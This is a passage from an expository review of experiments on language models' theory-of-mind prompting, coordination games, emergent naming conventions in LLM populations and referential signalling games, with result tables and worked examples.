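| Llama 2 7B | 47.5 | 31.5 | 70.5 | 28.3 | 24.0 | 40.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 41.3 | 52.3 | 61.8 | 39.3 | 16.5 | 35.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 41.0 | 56.3 | 70.5 | 67.3 | 34.0 | 81.0 |
| GPT-4 | 89.0 | 93.3 | 92.0 | 25.5 | 74.3 | 87.8 |

GPT-4 had little room to improve on BigToM, whose stories it had helped to write. When Wilf and colleagues put both steps into a single prompt, GPT-3.5 fell from 81% to 59% on ToMi. When people did the filtering, the model reached 96% on both sets, so most of the remaining errors came from the model's filtering.

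These gains need checking against true-belief questions, where Liam stays and watches the radish move. A model that always named the first container would get every false-belief question right but every true-belief question wrong. On ToMi, GPT-3.5's true-belief score was 77.5% with step-by-step reasoning and 51% with SimToM, so some of its gain may come from treating characters as ignorant more often. On BigToM, its true-belief score stayed above 90%, which makes the improvement there more convincing.

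### Splitting the task further

In *Perceptions to Beliefs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested which part of the task was hard. They had models list who perceived the information in each sentence of a story. Average accuracy was 78% on ToMi and 93% on FANToM, a set of conversations that people leave and rejoin. Even with the full story and the correct list in the prompt, GPT-4 Turbo answered 72% of ToMi's false-belief questions correctly and Claude 3 Sonnet 38%. When a program also deleted everything the character hadn't perceived, both reached about 99%. The models could mostly work out who perceived what, but they were bad at ignoring what the character hadn't perceived.

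Their method, PercepToM, therefore has the model write the list and uses ordinary code to do the deleting. It raised GPT-4o's score from 2% to 57% on the false-belief part of FANToM, where a model gets credit only if it answers five related questions correctly. But Llama 3 70B's score on ToMi's false-belief questions fell from 80% to 74%.

Jeon and Lee's method, PICTURE, keeps the whole story and asks the model to write down what the character does and doesn't know, then think step by step. For the radish story, GPT-3.5 wrote that Liam did not know about Owen's move, and answered correctly. With SimToM, it had kept only Liam's arrival and departure, left out the crate and answered "bottle". On 50 ToMi questions, SimToM's filter treated known events as unknown in 30% of cases and unknown events as known in 18%, compared with 6% and 2% for PICTURE. Jeon and Lee attribute SimToM's errors to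 the strict output format that filtering requires. PICTURE's success is consistent with Jung and colleagues' result if models need a character's ignorance stated explicitly, since a list of who saw what only implies it.

On FANToM's false-belief questions, SimToM raised GPT-4o's accuracy only slightly over step-by-step reasoning, from 77% to 80%, while PICTURE raised it to 92%.

Filtering also helps only when the text contains information to remove. To explain why someone hasn't replied to a message, a model has to guess at facts that the text leaves out. When Wilf and colleagues tried SimToM on real blog posts, GPT-3.5 sometimes made up missing facts. *Let's Put Ourselves in Sally's Shoes* (2025) describes a looser method for such cases, in which the experimenter starts the model's answer with "Let's put ourselves in Sally's shoes" and lets it continue.

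In *UniToMBench*, Thiyagarajan, Parimi and colleagues (2025) tested SimToM on ten kinds of social task, including hints, persuasion and faux pas. Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 27B did worse with it on all ten. GPT-4o improved on seven, for example from 77% to 84% on understanding hints, but dropped from 90% to 80% on false beliefs, the task Wilf and colleagues designed the method for.

### Models that already reason

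The reasoning models of 2025 and 2026 write out a long chain of thought before they answer, so they may already do what SimToM asks for. There is little evidence on whether more reasoning helps them, and most of it is discouraging. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that wrong answers are concentrated among the longest responses, most clearly on HiToM, a test with nested beliefs (what Anne thinks Bob thinks). Van Duijn and colleagues report that making OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini reason harder on such tests lowered their accuracy, and that limiting the length of the reasoning tended to restore it.

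More structured reasoning looks more promising. Van Duijn and colleagues describe thought-tracing, a method in which a model proposes several hypotheses about what someone is thinking and reweighs them as the person acts. Models using it outperformed o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 on several tests while producing less text.

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, compared several prompting methods, including SimToM, on OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-oss-20B. The best prompt without worked examples raised its score from 32.6% to 34.8% on HiToM and from 35.6% to 35.8% on OpenToM, another set of stories. A simple reminder of the character's mental state did more on a third test, SimpleToM, raising the score from 57.6% to 64.1%. Saxena and colleagues leave open whether much larger models would behave the same way. It therefore makes sense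 to run a task on a current model without the social step first, because the step may add nothing or do harm.

### Predicting a move and acting on it

A model can correctly identify someone's state of mind and still fail to use it to predict what they will do. SimpleToM contains short stories, such as one about a shopper who picks up groceries with a hidden defect. On these stories, Saxena and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B correctly identified what the character was aware of 99.4% of the time, but correctly predicted what the character would do only 28.9% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing between two options.

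In a game, the corresponding gap is between predicting the other player's move and choosing a good reply. Van Duijn and colleagues repeat an example from Riemer and colleagues, in which a player faces an opponent who always plays rock. A person who notices this plays paper, but a model may predict rock and then play scissors.

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, found a real case. They had GPT-4 and four other models play ten-round games against each other and against simple scripts. Each prompt contained the rules, the history so far and a request for a one-letter answer. GPT-4 did well in games that reward self-interest, such as the prisoner's dilemma, but badly in the Battle of the Sexes, where a couple wants to spend the evening together but one prefers football and the other ballet. Akata and colleagues called the options J and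 F (your points come first):

| | The other chooses J | The other chooses F |
|---|---|---|
| **You choose J** | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| **You choose F** | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

People often solve this game by taking turns. If both players alternate in step, each averages (10 + 7) / 2 = 8.5 points per round. If you always choose J while the other player alternates, you match only half the time, so you average (10 + 0) / 2 = 5 points and the other player averages (7 + 0) / 2 = 3.5. Insisting on J can work with a partner who gives in, because you would then earn 10 points every round, but a script that alternates whatever you do will never give in.

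GPT-4 chose its own favourite in all ten rounds against such a script. It did the same when the researchers changed the letters, the order of the options, the currency or the cover story. Yet when they asked it to predict the script's next move, it predicted the pattern correctly from round 5 onwards, or from round 3 when they showed it the same game as an outside observer.

When GPT-4 was asked to predict the other player's move before choosing its own, a method called social chain-of-thought, it began to alternate in round 5 and chose the same option as the scripted player in eight rounds out of ten instead of five. If the two mismatches came in rounds 2 and 4, as the reported rates suggest, GPT-4 earned (5 × 10 + 3 × 7) / 10 = 7.1 points per round and the scripted player 6.5. But the prompt doesn't always lead to turn-taking. When two copies of GPT-4 both used it, they matched in every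 round, but always on the first player's favourite, so one earned 10 points each time and the other 7.

In another experiment, 195 people played both the Battle of the Sexes and the prisoner's dilemma for ten rounds each. The researchers told them that their opponent might be a person or an AI, but it was always GPT-4, with or without the social step. In the Battle of the Sexes, people coordinated more often with the version that predicted first, and scored higher. The Bayes factor for scores was about 81, meaning that the data were about 81 times as likely if there was a difference as if there was none. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation rose slightly with the social step, but the Bayes factor for scores was 0.2, which favours no difference. People were also more likely to think the version with the social step was human.

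Considering the other player doesn't necessarily make a model kinder. Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 play a prisoner's dilemma in which players scored 8 each if both cooperated, and a player who defected against a cooperator scored 10. When told that its opponent would defect once and otherwise cooperate, GPT-4 defected in every round. It became more forgiving when told that other players sometimes make mistakes.

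### Did the model know, or did the prompt tell it?

GPT-4 may have improved in the Battle of the Sexes because it could already predict the other player's choices but wasn't using those predictions. The timing supports this explanation, since its predictions became correct in round 5 and its play became correct in the same round when the prompt included the social step. However, a model that predicts correctly when asked may not make the same prediction without being asked.

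The other explanation is that the prompt gave GPT-4 the strategy, since predicting the other player's move and then choosing is most of what a player needs to do in this game. The social prompt also let GPT-4 reason before choosing, while the basic prompt allowed only a one-letter answer, so the comparison can't separate the effect of social reasoning from that of reasoning in general. On SimpleToM, a reminder of the character's mental state raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy in predicting behaviour from 28.9% to 63.2%. Saxena and colleagues rightly say that such a recovery shows that the model could do better than it did with the ordinary prompt, but not that it already had all the knowledge it needed.

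SimToM has the same problem, because its prompt for ToMi includes rules, such as that characters who leave a room no longer know what happens there. Wilf and colleagues added these rules to the step-by-step prompt and concluded that they made no difference. GPT-3.5's overall score did change little, from 64.1% to 66.6%, but its false-belief score rose from 34% to 79%, close to SimToM's 81%, while its true-belief score fell. The rules alone therefore produced nearly all of SimToM's advantage over step-by-step reasoning on ToMi's false-belief questions. Jung and colleagues also criticise SimToM's prompts for containing hints tailored to each test.

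Wilf and colleagues included a control for the use of two prompts, in which GPT-3.5 first wrote general reasoning and then answered in a second prompt. It scored 32% on ToMi's false-belief questions, which suggests that a second prompt doesn't help by itself. But GPT-3.5 scored 67% when it answered directly, so the control lowered its score and is a weak baseline for comparison.

In a game, an experimenter can separate the explanations with a few extra conditions:

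| Condition | What it tests |
|---|---|
| The model writes about the payoffs, at the same length, before choosing | Whether any extra reasoning would have helped |
| A separate call asks for the prediction, and the harness keeps the answer out of the player's prompt | Whether the model can predict the move, without affecting how it plays |
| The harness inserts a prediction, correct in some games and wrong in others | Whether the model uses a prediction once it has one |
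| The two players have opposite labels for the same option | Whether the model only repeats the letter it has just predicted |

In the first condition, the experimenter should read what the model writes, because the model may predict its partner's moves without being asked. The last condition matters because the best reply in the Battle of the Sexes is the same letter as the prediction, so a model that copied its own prediction would coordinate whenever the prediction was right. Copying might also explain the slight rise in mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, where a player who expects cooperation would earn more in that round by defecting.

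It is reasonable to conclude that the model could predict its partner but wasn't using the prediction if it predicts well in the separate call, writing about payoffs doesn't help, and the gain remains when the labels are changed. If writing about payoffs helps just as much, the social wording probably didn't cause the gain.

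## Setting up a population in which a shared convention can form

A convention is a shared choice among equally good options that each party expects the others to make, such as which side of the road to drive on. In the naming game, which goes back to work by Luc Steels in 1995, two players each pick a name and score if the names match. Any matching name scores equally well, unlike in the Battle of the Sexes, where the players can prefer different agreements. If an experimenter repeats the naming game with changing pairs from a larger population, everyone may settle on one name, even though each player only tries to match their current partner.

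### The rules and the prompt

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, ran the game with populations of 24 agents. All the agents in a population were copies of one model: Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The names were ten letters of the alphabet. Each step of the game goes like this:

1. The harness picks two agents at random.
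2. It sends each of them the rules, the agent's own recent history and the ten letters, in a new random order so that no letter benefits from coming first.
3. Each agent picks a letter without seeing the other's choice.
4. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If they differ, both lose 50.
5. The harness adds both letters and the payoff to each agent's memory, which holds only its last five interactions.

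An agent's memory starts empty, so its first choice is a guess. The full prompt is in the supplement to the preprint by Ashery and colleagues (2024).

| What the prompt tells the agent | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Two players, called Player 1 and Player 2, are in a "partnership game" that lasts 100 rounds | There is a population, and the partner keeps changing |
| The payoffs for matching and for not matching | Nobody earns anything extra if the whole population agrees |
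| Each player wants to maximise its own points, given how the other behaves | Any strategy for doing so |
| Both players' choices and the payoff in up to five past rounds, and the current score | Anything that happened between other agents |
| It should think step by step and examine the history | How to use the history |

The prompt misleadingly lists all of an agent's past partners as Player 2, though the agent may have met five different ones. The instruction to think step by step also has less effect than a reader might expect, because the model has to give its letter before its reason, and the harness cuts off the output after six tokens (words or pieces of words). Ashery and colleagues put the answer first so that a bias in the model's written reasoning couldn't influence its choice.

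The prompt explicitly encourages each pair to match, with the words REWARDED and PUNISHED in capitals, so the experiment can't show that models coordinate without being asked. But the prompt has no instruction to agree across a population, so that wider agreement could still be emergent.

### Four agents and two names

A small example shows why agreement in pairs doesn't automatically spread to a group. Suppose there are only two names, Q and M. In this version of the game, Llama 3.1 repeated its first name 99.4% of the time if it had matched, and switched to its partner's name 97.3% of the time if it hadn't. Four agents that usually behave this way might play as follows:

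| Step | Agents | Choices | Points each | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | Q, M | −50 | Both guess |
| 2 | 3 and 4 | M, M | +100 | Both guess |
| 3 | 1 and 3 | M, M | +100 | Agent 1 switches, agent 3 repeats |
| 4 | 2 and 4 | Q, M | −50 | Agent 2 switches, agent 4 repeats |
| 5 | 2 and 3 | M, M | +100 | Agent 2 switches back, agent 3 repeats |

In step 6, agent 1 meets agent 4 and plays M. Agent 4 has had a match on M followed by a mismatch, and Llama 3.1 switches to Q in that situation 84% of the time. If agent 4 switches, agent 1 will lean towards Q next. The lean towards Q will have moved between agents, but the group will again have one agent leaning towards Q and three towards M, as it did at the start.

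This would go on forever if agents always repeated their name after a match and always took their partner's name after a mismatch. A match changes nothing and a mismatch only swaps the two names, so the number of agents leaning towards each name would never change. A group can reach agreement only if its agents sometimes break this rule. In the other 16% of cases, agent 4 sticks with M, so all four agents have just matched on M and the name will probably last.

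### What the populations did

Populations of all four models settled on a single name. Three models needed about 15 population rounds, and Llama 2 took longer. In later papers from the same group, a population round has as many pairings as there are agents, so each agent gets about two turns. Most early pairings failed, and several names were about equally popular for a while before one quickly took over. In further tests with Llama 3, populations of up to 200 agents converged, as did populations that could choose from all 26 letters.

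Some names won far more often than others, although equally good names should win about equally often. Sometimes each agent preferred the winning name from the start. When the whole alphabet was available, agents with empty memories strongly preferred A, and populations settled on A. In other cases, agents had no detectable preference at first. Given only Q and M, Llama 3.1 chose M in 5,079 of 10,000 first moves, which is consistent with chance, yet its populations settled on M in all 40 runs. Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias.

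The bias appears once agents have some history. An agent that played M while its partner played Q, then played Q while its partner played M, chose M next 84.8% of the time. When the letters were swapped, so that the agent played Q first and then M and failed to match both times, it chose Q next only 45.1% of the time. On average, agents whose first two attempts failed therefore chose M more often than Q, so more pairs matched on M, and those matches made M still more common.

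"No individual bias" thus means only that the first move is unbiased. A single model already reacts unevenly to past failures, and a researcher could detect this by showing one copy some made-up histories. The agents still have to interact to produce real histories of this kind and to turn a moderate lean into a unanimous result.

Ashery and colleagues tested how firmly a convention holds by filling every agent's memory with one name and then adding committed agents, which always play the other name. The critical mass is the smallest number of committed agents that makes the rest switch. In the table below, M is the stronger name, the one that populations tended to settle on when they started without a convention.

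| Model | Runs (of 40) won by M | Critical mass to overturn M | Critical mass to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 40 | 6 of 48 agents (12.5%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40 | 10 of 24 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 36 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

The zero means that Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q for M without any committed agents. A similar experiment with people found a critical mass of 25%, and theoretical models give figures from 10% to 40%. The language models' results aren't strictly comparable, because in this test the Llama 3 agents remembered three interactions instead of five, and their figures come from three runs instead of ten.

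The collective bias is clear in the three Llama models but less certain in Claude. Claude's runs split 26 to 14, and 40 tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 8% of the time. The choice of names also matters, since Llama 3 populations choosing between F and J settled on F in only 24 of 40 runs. But biased outcomes persisted when Ashery and colleagues rewrote the prompt as a narrative or as bullet points, and when they replaced the letters with random six-character strings.

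### Two objections

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that these conventions are less spontaneous than they look. One of their objections is to a line in Ashery and colleagues' code, which they identify as the deletion rule from the classic naming game, a simulation without language models. In that game, each agent keeps a list of words. A speaker says one of its words, and if the listener has that word too, both delete all their others. If not, the listener adds it. Barrie and Törnberg argue that if the code makes agents keep only the name that worked, it is trivial that agents repeat it.

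Their other objection is data leakage. Papers about coordination games are probably in the training data, so a model might recognise the situation and reproduce the known result. To check, they gave 14 models the rules from the original prompt and asked whether the setup resembled any existing model or theory in social science, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would "converge globally". They asked each model these questions ten times, had GPT-4.1 classify the answers, and checked the classifications by hand.

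Most of the models, including those from the original experiment, identified the game as a coordination game and repeating a successful choice as the best strategy. Fewer, though still many, predicted that the game would settle on a single outcome. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising the names would help, because the structure of the game would remain recognisable. They would find a completely new game more convincing, but admit that it is hard to invent one from which we could still learn about human behaviour.

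These questions show what a model can recognise when asked, but not whether it recognises the game while playing or whether its choices depend on that recognition. The last question also presupposes that the game converges.

### The reply

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery and colleagues asked eight models, five times each, whether the prompt described a game against a single player or a whole population. Every answer was a single player. GPT-4.1's prediction to Barrie and Törnberg that the players would "lock in" to their first success therefore described two players who keep meeting. If agents in a population did the same, different pairs would lock in to different names, and the population would stay divided.

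They also argue that a model following a memorised script would keep to an established convention, as the model itself advises, yet committed minorities can overturn one. Llama 3.1 populations even abandoned a convention without a committed minority. The literature on coordination games also offers no basis for choosing between Q and M.

The point about a single opponent is the strongest, because it means the agents can't have been aiming for agreement across a population. The argument from minorities is weaker. It rules out a fixed script, but an agent that recognised a coordination game and tried to match its recent partners would also switch after repeatedly meeting the other name.

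### What the update rule does

The reply from Ashery and colleagues is vague about the deletion rule. They call it "an integral part of this paradigm" and write that it "is implemented accordingly", which sounds like a concession. But in the procedure their paper describes, agents see the full list of names at every step and their memory records failures as well as successes, so a match removes no names from their options.

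Their results also rule out a deletion rule for the language-model agents. Llama 3.1 nearly always repeated a name after a match, but not every time. The stronger evidence is that its populations switched to M after starting with only Q in every memory, which would have been impossible if the program had reduced each agent's options to Q.

The line that Barrie and Törnberg cite is in NG_module.py. According to the notes in cjbarrie's *AI-norms*, Barrie's copy of the code, that file generates data for the theoretical model, and other scripts run the language-model agents. Barrie and Törnberg most likely mistook the deletion rule of the classic simulation, which the paper uses as a comparison, for the rule that governed the agents.

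Their objection does fit some other experiments. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) kept the classic rule and let a model make only the listener's decision. The model sees its list of words and a new one, and answers yes or no to "Do we add w to the list?" If the answer is yes, the program deletes every other word from both agents' lists. If the answer is no, the program adds the word. These consequences hardly match the question, and the program itself produces much of the agreement.

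### What each side establishes

Barrie and Törnberg are wrong about the update rule, as far as the paper and the notes on the code show. Even if repetition were built in, the four-agent example shows that repeating a name after success isn't enough to make a group agree on one. They are right that the experiment can't show where the agents' habits come from. A model might repeat a successful name because its training data covers coordination games, because people generally do so, or because it tends to continue any pattern in its prompt.

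The agreement across the population can still be emergent. Training may have taught each agent how to respond to a partner, but it didn't teach the agents that they belonged to a population. However, the experiment can't support the claim that models spontaneously form societies as people do.

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) adds that the experimenter gave the agents their reason to match by awarding points for it. Earlier theoretical work had already shown that payoffs for matching produce conventions, so the result shows that models can sustain a convention when they are rewarded for it, but not which conventions they would form without the points.

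### Population size

In a large enough population, repeated runs do not produce different conventions. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, showed this by simulating populations too large to run with real models. With two words and a memory of five interactions, an agent can have only 1,365 histories, so they gave each history to a model and recorded the probability that it would choose each word. Simulated agents then chose words according to those probabilities. The results closely matched those of smaller experiments in which the models themselves played.

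The experiments used GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, with eleven pairs of socially loaded words such as "he" and "she". In populations of 24, interaction sometimes created a preference that individual agents lacked, and sometimes strengthened or reversed one they already had. For example, individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

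With GPT-4o and the pair "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended on "African" rose steadily with the number of agents:

| Agents | Runs ending on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

In a small group, a few early matches can, by chance, fill most agents' memories with either word. In a large group, these chance effects largely cancel out, and the model's lopsided reactions determine the result. The outcome became certain at sizes ranging from two agents (Llama with "short" and "tall") to about 10,000 (QwQ with "Black" and "White"). For two pairs of words, large Llama populations never agreed.

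Flint and colleagues describe a very large population with an equation. Let x_k be the share of agents whose memory is in state k, and let P_k(i, j) be the probability that an agent in state i ends up in state k after meeting an agent in state j. Then

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

The first term counts agents leaving state k, and the double sum counts agents arriving in it. Full agreement on either word is a fixed point, where the shares stop changing. For most models and word pairs, agreement on the favoured word is stable, while agreement on the other word may or may not be. When both are stable, a large population would keep the less favoured word if it started in full agreement on it, but would never reach that agreement from empty memories.

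For Anagnou and Salge, a regularity counts as a norm only if similar communities could have settled on a different one, so these conventions stop being norms once the population is large enough. An experimenter who ran 40 large populations and saw the same name win every time might mistake this for a well-replicated group choice, when the model's reactions had fixed the outcome in advance. It is worth running several population sizes, including small ones, and reporting how often each name wins.

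### Networks and memory

In these experiments any agent could meet any other, which is rarely true in practical use. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) put simulated agents with the same recorded probabilities on networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents, where each could meet only its neighbours (*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*). When every agent had four neighbours, agreement took up to twelve times as long as in a fully mixed population.

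The same word usually won on every kind of network, with two exceptions among 42 combinations of model and word pair. With GPT-4o, "she" won every run in fully mixed populations of 100,000, while "he" won every run when each agent had four neighbours. A network can also make agreement possible. Llama populations of this size never settled on "young" or "old" when fully mixed, but always did with four fixed neighbours. They failed again when the researchers reshuffled everyone's neighbours before each interaction, so repeated meetings between the same agents made the difference.

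Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, ran 432 games with Gemini 2.0 Flash on networks of 16 agents with three neighbours each. More memory made agreement harder. On networks without tight clusters, agents that remembered two interactions chose the same name in 99.6% of late pairings, while those that remembered ten did so in 85.2%. Agents with a memory of ten settled faster on clustered networks, after about 190 pairings compared with 615, but more names survived because different clusters settled on different ones. A high rate of matching between neighbours is therefore poor evidence that the whole population shares a convention, so an experimenter also needs to count the names still in use.

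Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found that the agents' choices closely followed fictitious play, a rule from game theory in which a player assumes that partners will behave as they have recently and chooses the best response. However, their prompt tells agents to work out from their history which choice is most likely to succeed. That is almost a description of fictitious play, so the good fit may partly reflect the instruction. The prompt also calls the game a "coordination game", so the experiment cannot test whether the agents recognised the kind of game.

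Networks also change how many committed agents it takes to overturn a convention. Passaro and colleagues tested populations of 10,000 on a network where a few agents, the hubs, had far more neighbours than the rest. The median critical mass was 3% when the committed agents were the hubs, 16% when they were placed at random, and 35% when they had the fewest neighbours. The same population can therefore look much easier or somewhat harder to sway than the human groups, whose threshold was 25%, depending on where the committed agents are placed.

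## Setting up two agents so that they invent a code

To study how a code arises, an experimenter needs one agent that knows something and another that can learn it only from the first agent's symbols. The naming game doesn't provide this, because its names don't stand for anything. Two players who both choose Q match without telling each other anything.

The philosopher David Lewis described the simplest case in his 1969 book *Convention*, in response to a puzzle about language. Words seem to get their meanings by convention, but people could hardly have agreed on the first words without already having a language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Convention* (2007) quotes Bertrand Russell, who found it hard to imagine "a parliament of hitherto speechless elders" deciding to call a cow a cow.

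In Lewis's signalling game, a sender sees a target and sends a signal that has no agreed meaning. The receiver sees only the signal and has to pick the target, and both players win if the receiver is right. Suppose the target is a cow or a wolf and the signals are A and B. A pair that uses A for the cow and B for the wolf always wins, and so does a pair with the opposite code. But a pair can get stuck without a code. If the sender always sends A, the receiver may as well ignore it, and if the receiver ignores the signals, the sender has no reason to vary them. With more animals, a pair can end up with a code that only partly works, for example with one signal for wolves and another for both sheep and goats.

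Most experiments use a variant called a referential game, in which the receiver picks the target from a short list of candidates. An experimenter can score the game without understanding the messages.

### Learning a vocabulary from the prompt

Earlier research mostly used small neural networks that learned by adjusting their weights after each round. A language model's weights stay fixed while it plays, so it has to learn in context. The harness puts earlier examples in the prompt, and the model continues the pattern.

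Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef (2024), in *Searching for Structure*, had two copies of Llama 3 70B play in this way. Each of the 27 stimuli was one of three shapes in one of three colours, shown once, twice or three times. Each stimulus started with a word of two to four random syllables, such as "watopo", so no part of a word meant anything. The agents learned words for 15 of the stimuli, and the researchers kept the other 12 for a final test.

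To get a word from the sender, the harness lists the other stimuli with their words and ends with the target, leaving its word for the model to fill in. The new word replaces the old one in that agent's vocabulary, with a note on whether the last exchange about that stimulus succeeded. To get the receiver's guess, the harness inserts each candidate into the prompt in turn and picks the one the model gives the highest probability. It uses this method because the model answered multiple-choice questions unreliably.

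The pairs succeeded in about 70% of exchanges in the first round and about 75% later, which was not a significant rise. Guessing would give 25%. However, their words changed a lot. In the most structured run, the start of a word came to indicate the shape and the end the number, so "ginupepi" meant two of the second shape and "ginupitite" meant three. The agent extended this pattern to stimuli it had never named. But it mostly failed to distinguish colours, and used "ginupepi" whether the shapes were blue, orange or green.

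Kouwenhoven and colleagues then passed the languages down through eight generations, with each new pair learning part of the previous pair's vocabulary. The words became easier to learn, but the share of distinct words fell from 71% to 52%, and communication didn't improve. In similar experiments with people, the need to be understood usually keeps the words distinct.

### Human, model and mixed pairs

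Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) made a direct comparison in *Shaping Shared Languages*. They had 15 pairs of people play the same game and another 15 people play it with Llama 3. They told everyone that their partner was human.

Before the game began, people reproduced about 10% of the random words exactly, while the model, which had the list in its prompt, reproduced 45%. Yet human pairs improved from 52% success in the first round to 80% in the fourth, and ended up slightly ahead of the model pairs. Mixed pairs succeeded about 66% of the time.

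The human pairs' words were shorter and more varied than the models', with about 84% of them distinct, compared with 62% for the models. Some people doubled a word to show number, as in "pufepufe" for two green shapes. The mixed pairs' vocabularies were more like the humans' than the models', which Kouwenhoven and colleagues take as a sign that the model was the more flexible partner.

They suggest that the models could succeed despite using the same word for several meanings because the receiver had only four candidates to choose from. If "ginupepi" can mean three things but only one of them is among the candidates, the receiver will still get it right. The success rate is therefore a poor measure of how good the code is.

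### Measuring the structure of a code

In a compositional code, parts of a message stand for parts of the meaning, as in "red circle" and "red square". The usual measure of this is topographic similarity, based on an idea of Brighton and Kirby, in *Understanding Linguistic Evolution by Visualizing the Emergence of Topographic Mappings* (2006), that similar meanings should have similar signals. For every pair of objects o and o′, the experimenter counts the features that differ, d(o, o′), and the symbols that differ between their messages, d(m, m′). Then

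topographic similarity = ρ(d(o, o′), d(m, m′))

where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation over all the pairs. It runs from −1 to 1.

Take two colours, two shapes and messages of two letters. Here are three possible codes:

| Object | One symbol per feature | Scrambled | Colour only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | AA | AA | AA |
| Red square | AB | BB | AA |
| Blue circle | BA | AB | BB |
| Blue square | BB | BA | BB |
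| **Topographic similarity** | **1** | **−0.5** | **0.5** |

Of the six pairs of objects, two (red circle with blue square, and red square with blue circle) differ in both features, and the other four differ in one. In the first code, the same two pairs differ in both letters, so the distances agree perfectly and the score is 1.

In the scrambled code, the pairs that differ in both letters are the two red objects and the two blue ones, which differ only in shape. So a third of the pairs are far apart in meaning, a third are far apart in their messages, and none are far apart in both. With only two possible distances on each side, the correlation is

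(0 − 1/3 × 1/3) / (1/3 × 2/3) = −0.5

Yet a receiver who had memorised this code would identify every object correctly. One using the colour-only code couldn't tell a circle from a square, even though that code has higher topographic similarity. Topographic similarity and accuracy therefore can't replace each other.

A high score is also weak evidence when there are few objects. There are 24 ways to assign the four messages to the four objects, and 8 of them have one symbol per feature, so a random code would score 1 a third of the time. The score also depends on how distances are measured. *Emergence of Numeric Concepts in Multi-Agent Autonomous Communication* (2019) scored one perfectly compositional code with four combinations of distance measures and got results from 0.24 to 1.00. *Linking Emergent and Natural Languages via Corpus Transfer* (2022) criticises the score as too rigid because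 it ignores context and the forms that words take. A fully compositional language can also score lower if its word order is free.

### Five kinds of memory

In *From Signals to Structure*, Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) varied what the agents could remember. Two copies of GPT-5.4 Mini played 200 rounds with eight objects that differed in colour (red or blue), shape (circle or square) and size (small or large). In each round, the sender saw four candidates and the target, then sent a three-letter message using an alphabet of three letters. The receiver saw the candidates and the message and guessed the target, and then both agents learned the right answer.

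All agents saw their last 20 rounds. Four of the five designs added something to this. The table gives the results for the last 50 rounds, averaged over three runs:

| Added memory | Accuracy | Topographic similarity |
|---|---|---|
| A shared table of messages that had worked, kept by the harness | 0.827 | −0.002 |
| None | 0.660 | 0.347 |
| A private notebook of up to 150 words, rewritten every round | 0.653 | 0.000 |
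| A private list of ten entries, with one edit allowed per round | 0.527 | 0.179 |
| The same list and a one-line note for general rules | 0.460 | 0.116 |

The shared table produced the best accuracy and almost no structure. Talebirad and colleagues say these agents didn't need to form a convention because they could read the meanings off the table. That is a little harsh, since the entries came from messages the agents had chosen. But the harness stored those entries for them and gave both agents the same record.

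Guessing would give 0.25, but that is too low a bar for judging the other results. Suppose a pair had agreed on a message for red and a message for blue, and nothing else. The receiver could rule out every candidate of the wrong colour and would be right about 49% of the time. If the messages gave colour and shape but never size, only one other object would share the target's message. It would be among the three wrong candidates with a probability of 3/7, so the accuracy would be

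4/7 + 3/7 × 1/2 ≈ 0.79

A pair can therefore reach an accuracy of 0.66 with a code that can't distinguish all eight objects. In the runs without added memory, 75% of objects had the same usual message as another object. The pairs with a list and a note did worse than a pair that could only name colours.

The lists failed because old and contradictory entries piled up. The one-line notes were meant to hold insights such as "the first letter gives the colour", but by round 30 they had become reminders that repeated the prompt. With the notebooks, accuracy reached 0.767 in rounds 101 to 150 and then fell, apparently because senders kept giving old messages new meanings, which made the receiver's notes wrong.

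### How many messages to allow

The number of possible messages, called the channel capacity, is the size of the alphabet raised to the power of the message length. An alphabet of three letters and a message length of three give 3³ = 27 messages. A code needs at least eight messages to give each of the eight objects its own. Exactly eight should be the best number, according to a common argument from information theory, because a channel with no spare messages pushes agents towards an efficient code.

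The agents did poorly with eight messages, averaging 0.542 accuracy both with and without a notebook. Runs tended either to go fairly well or to stay poor. When two objects get the same message early on, the agents can repair the code only by finding an unused message, and with eight messages there may be only one. With 25 messages, accuracy rose to 0.867 with a notebook and 0.747 without.

But this comparison also changes the length of the messages. Eight messages means three letters from an alphabet of two, while 25 means two letters from an alphabet of five, and Talebirad and colleagues found that longer messages were harder to coordinate. Comparing only the three-letter messages avoids this problem:

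| Possible messages | Runs per design | Accuracy with notebook | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 0.542 | 0.542 |
| 27 | 3 | 0.653 | 0.660 |
| 64 | 3 | 0.760 | 0.580 |
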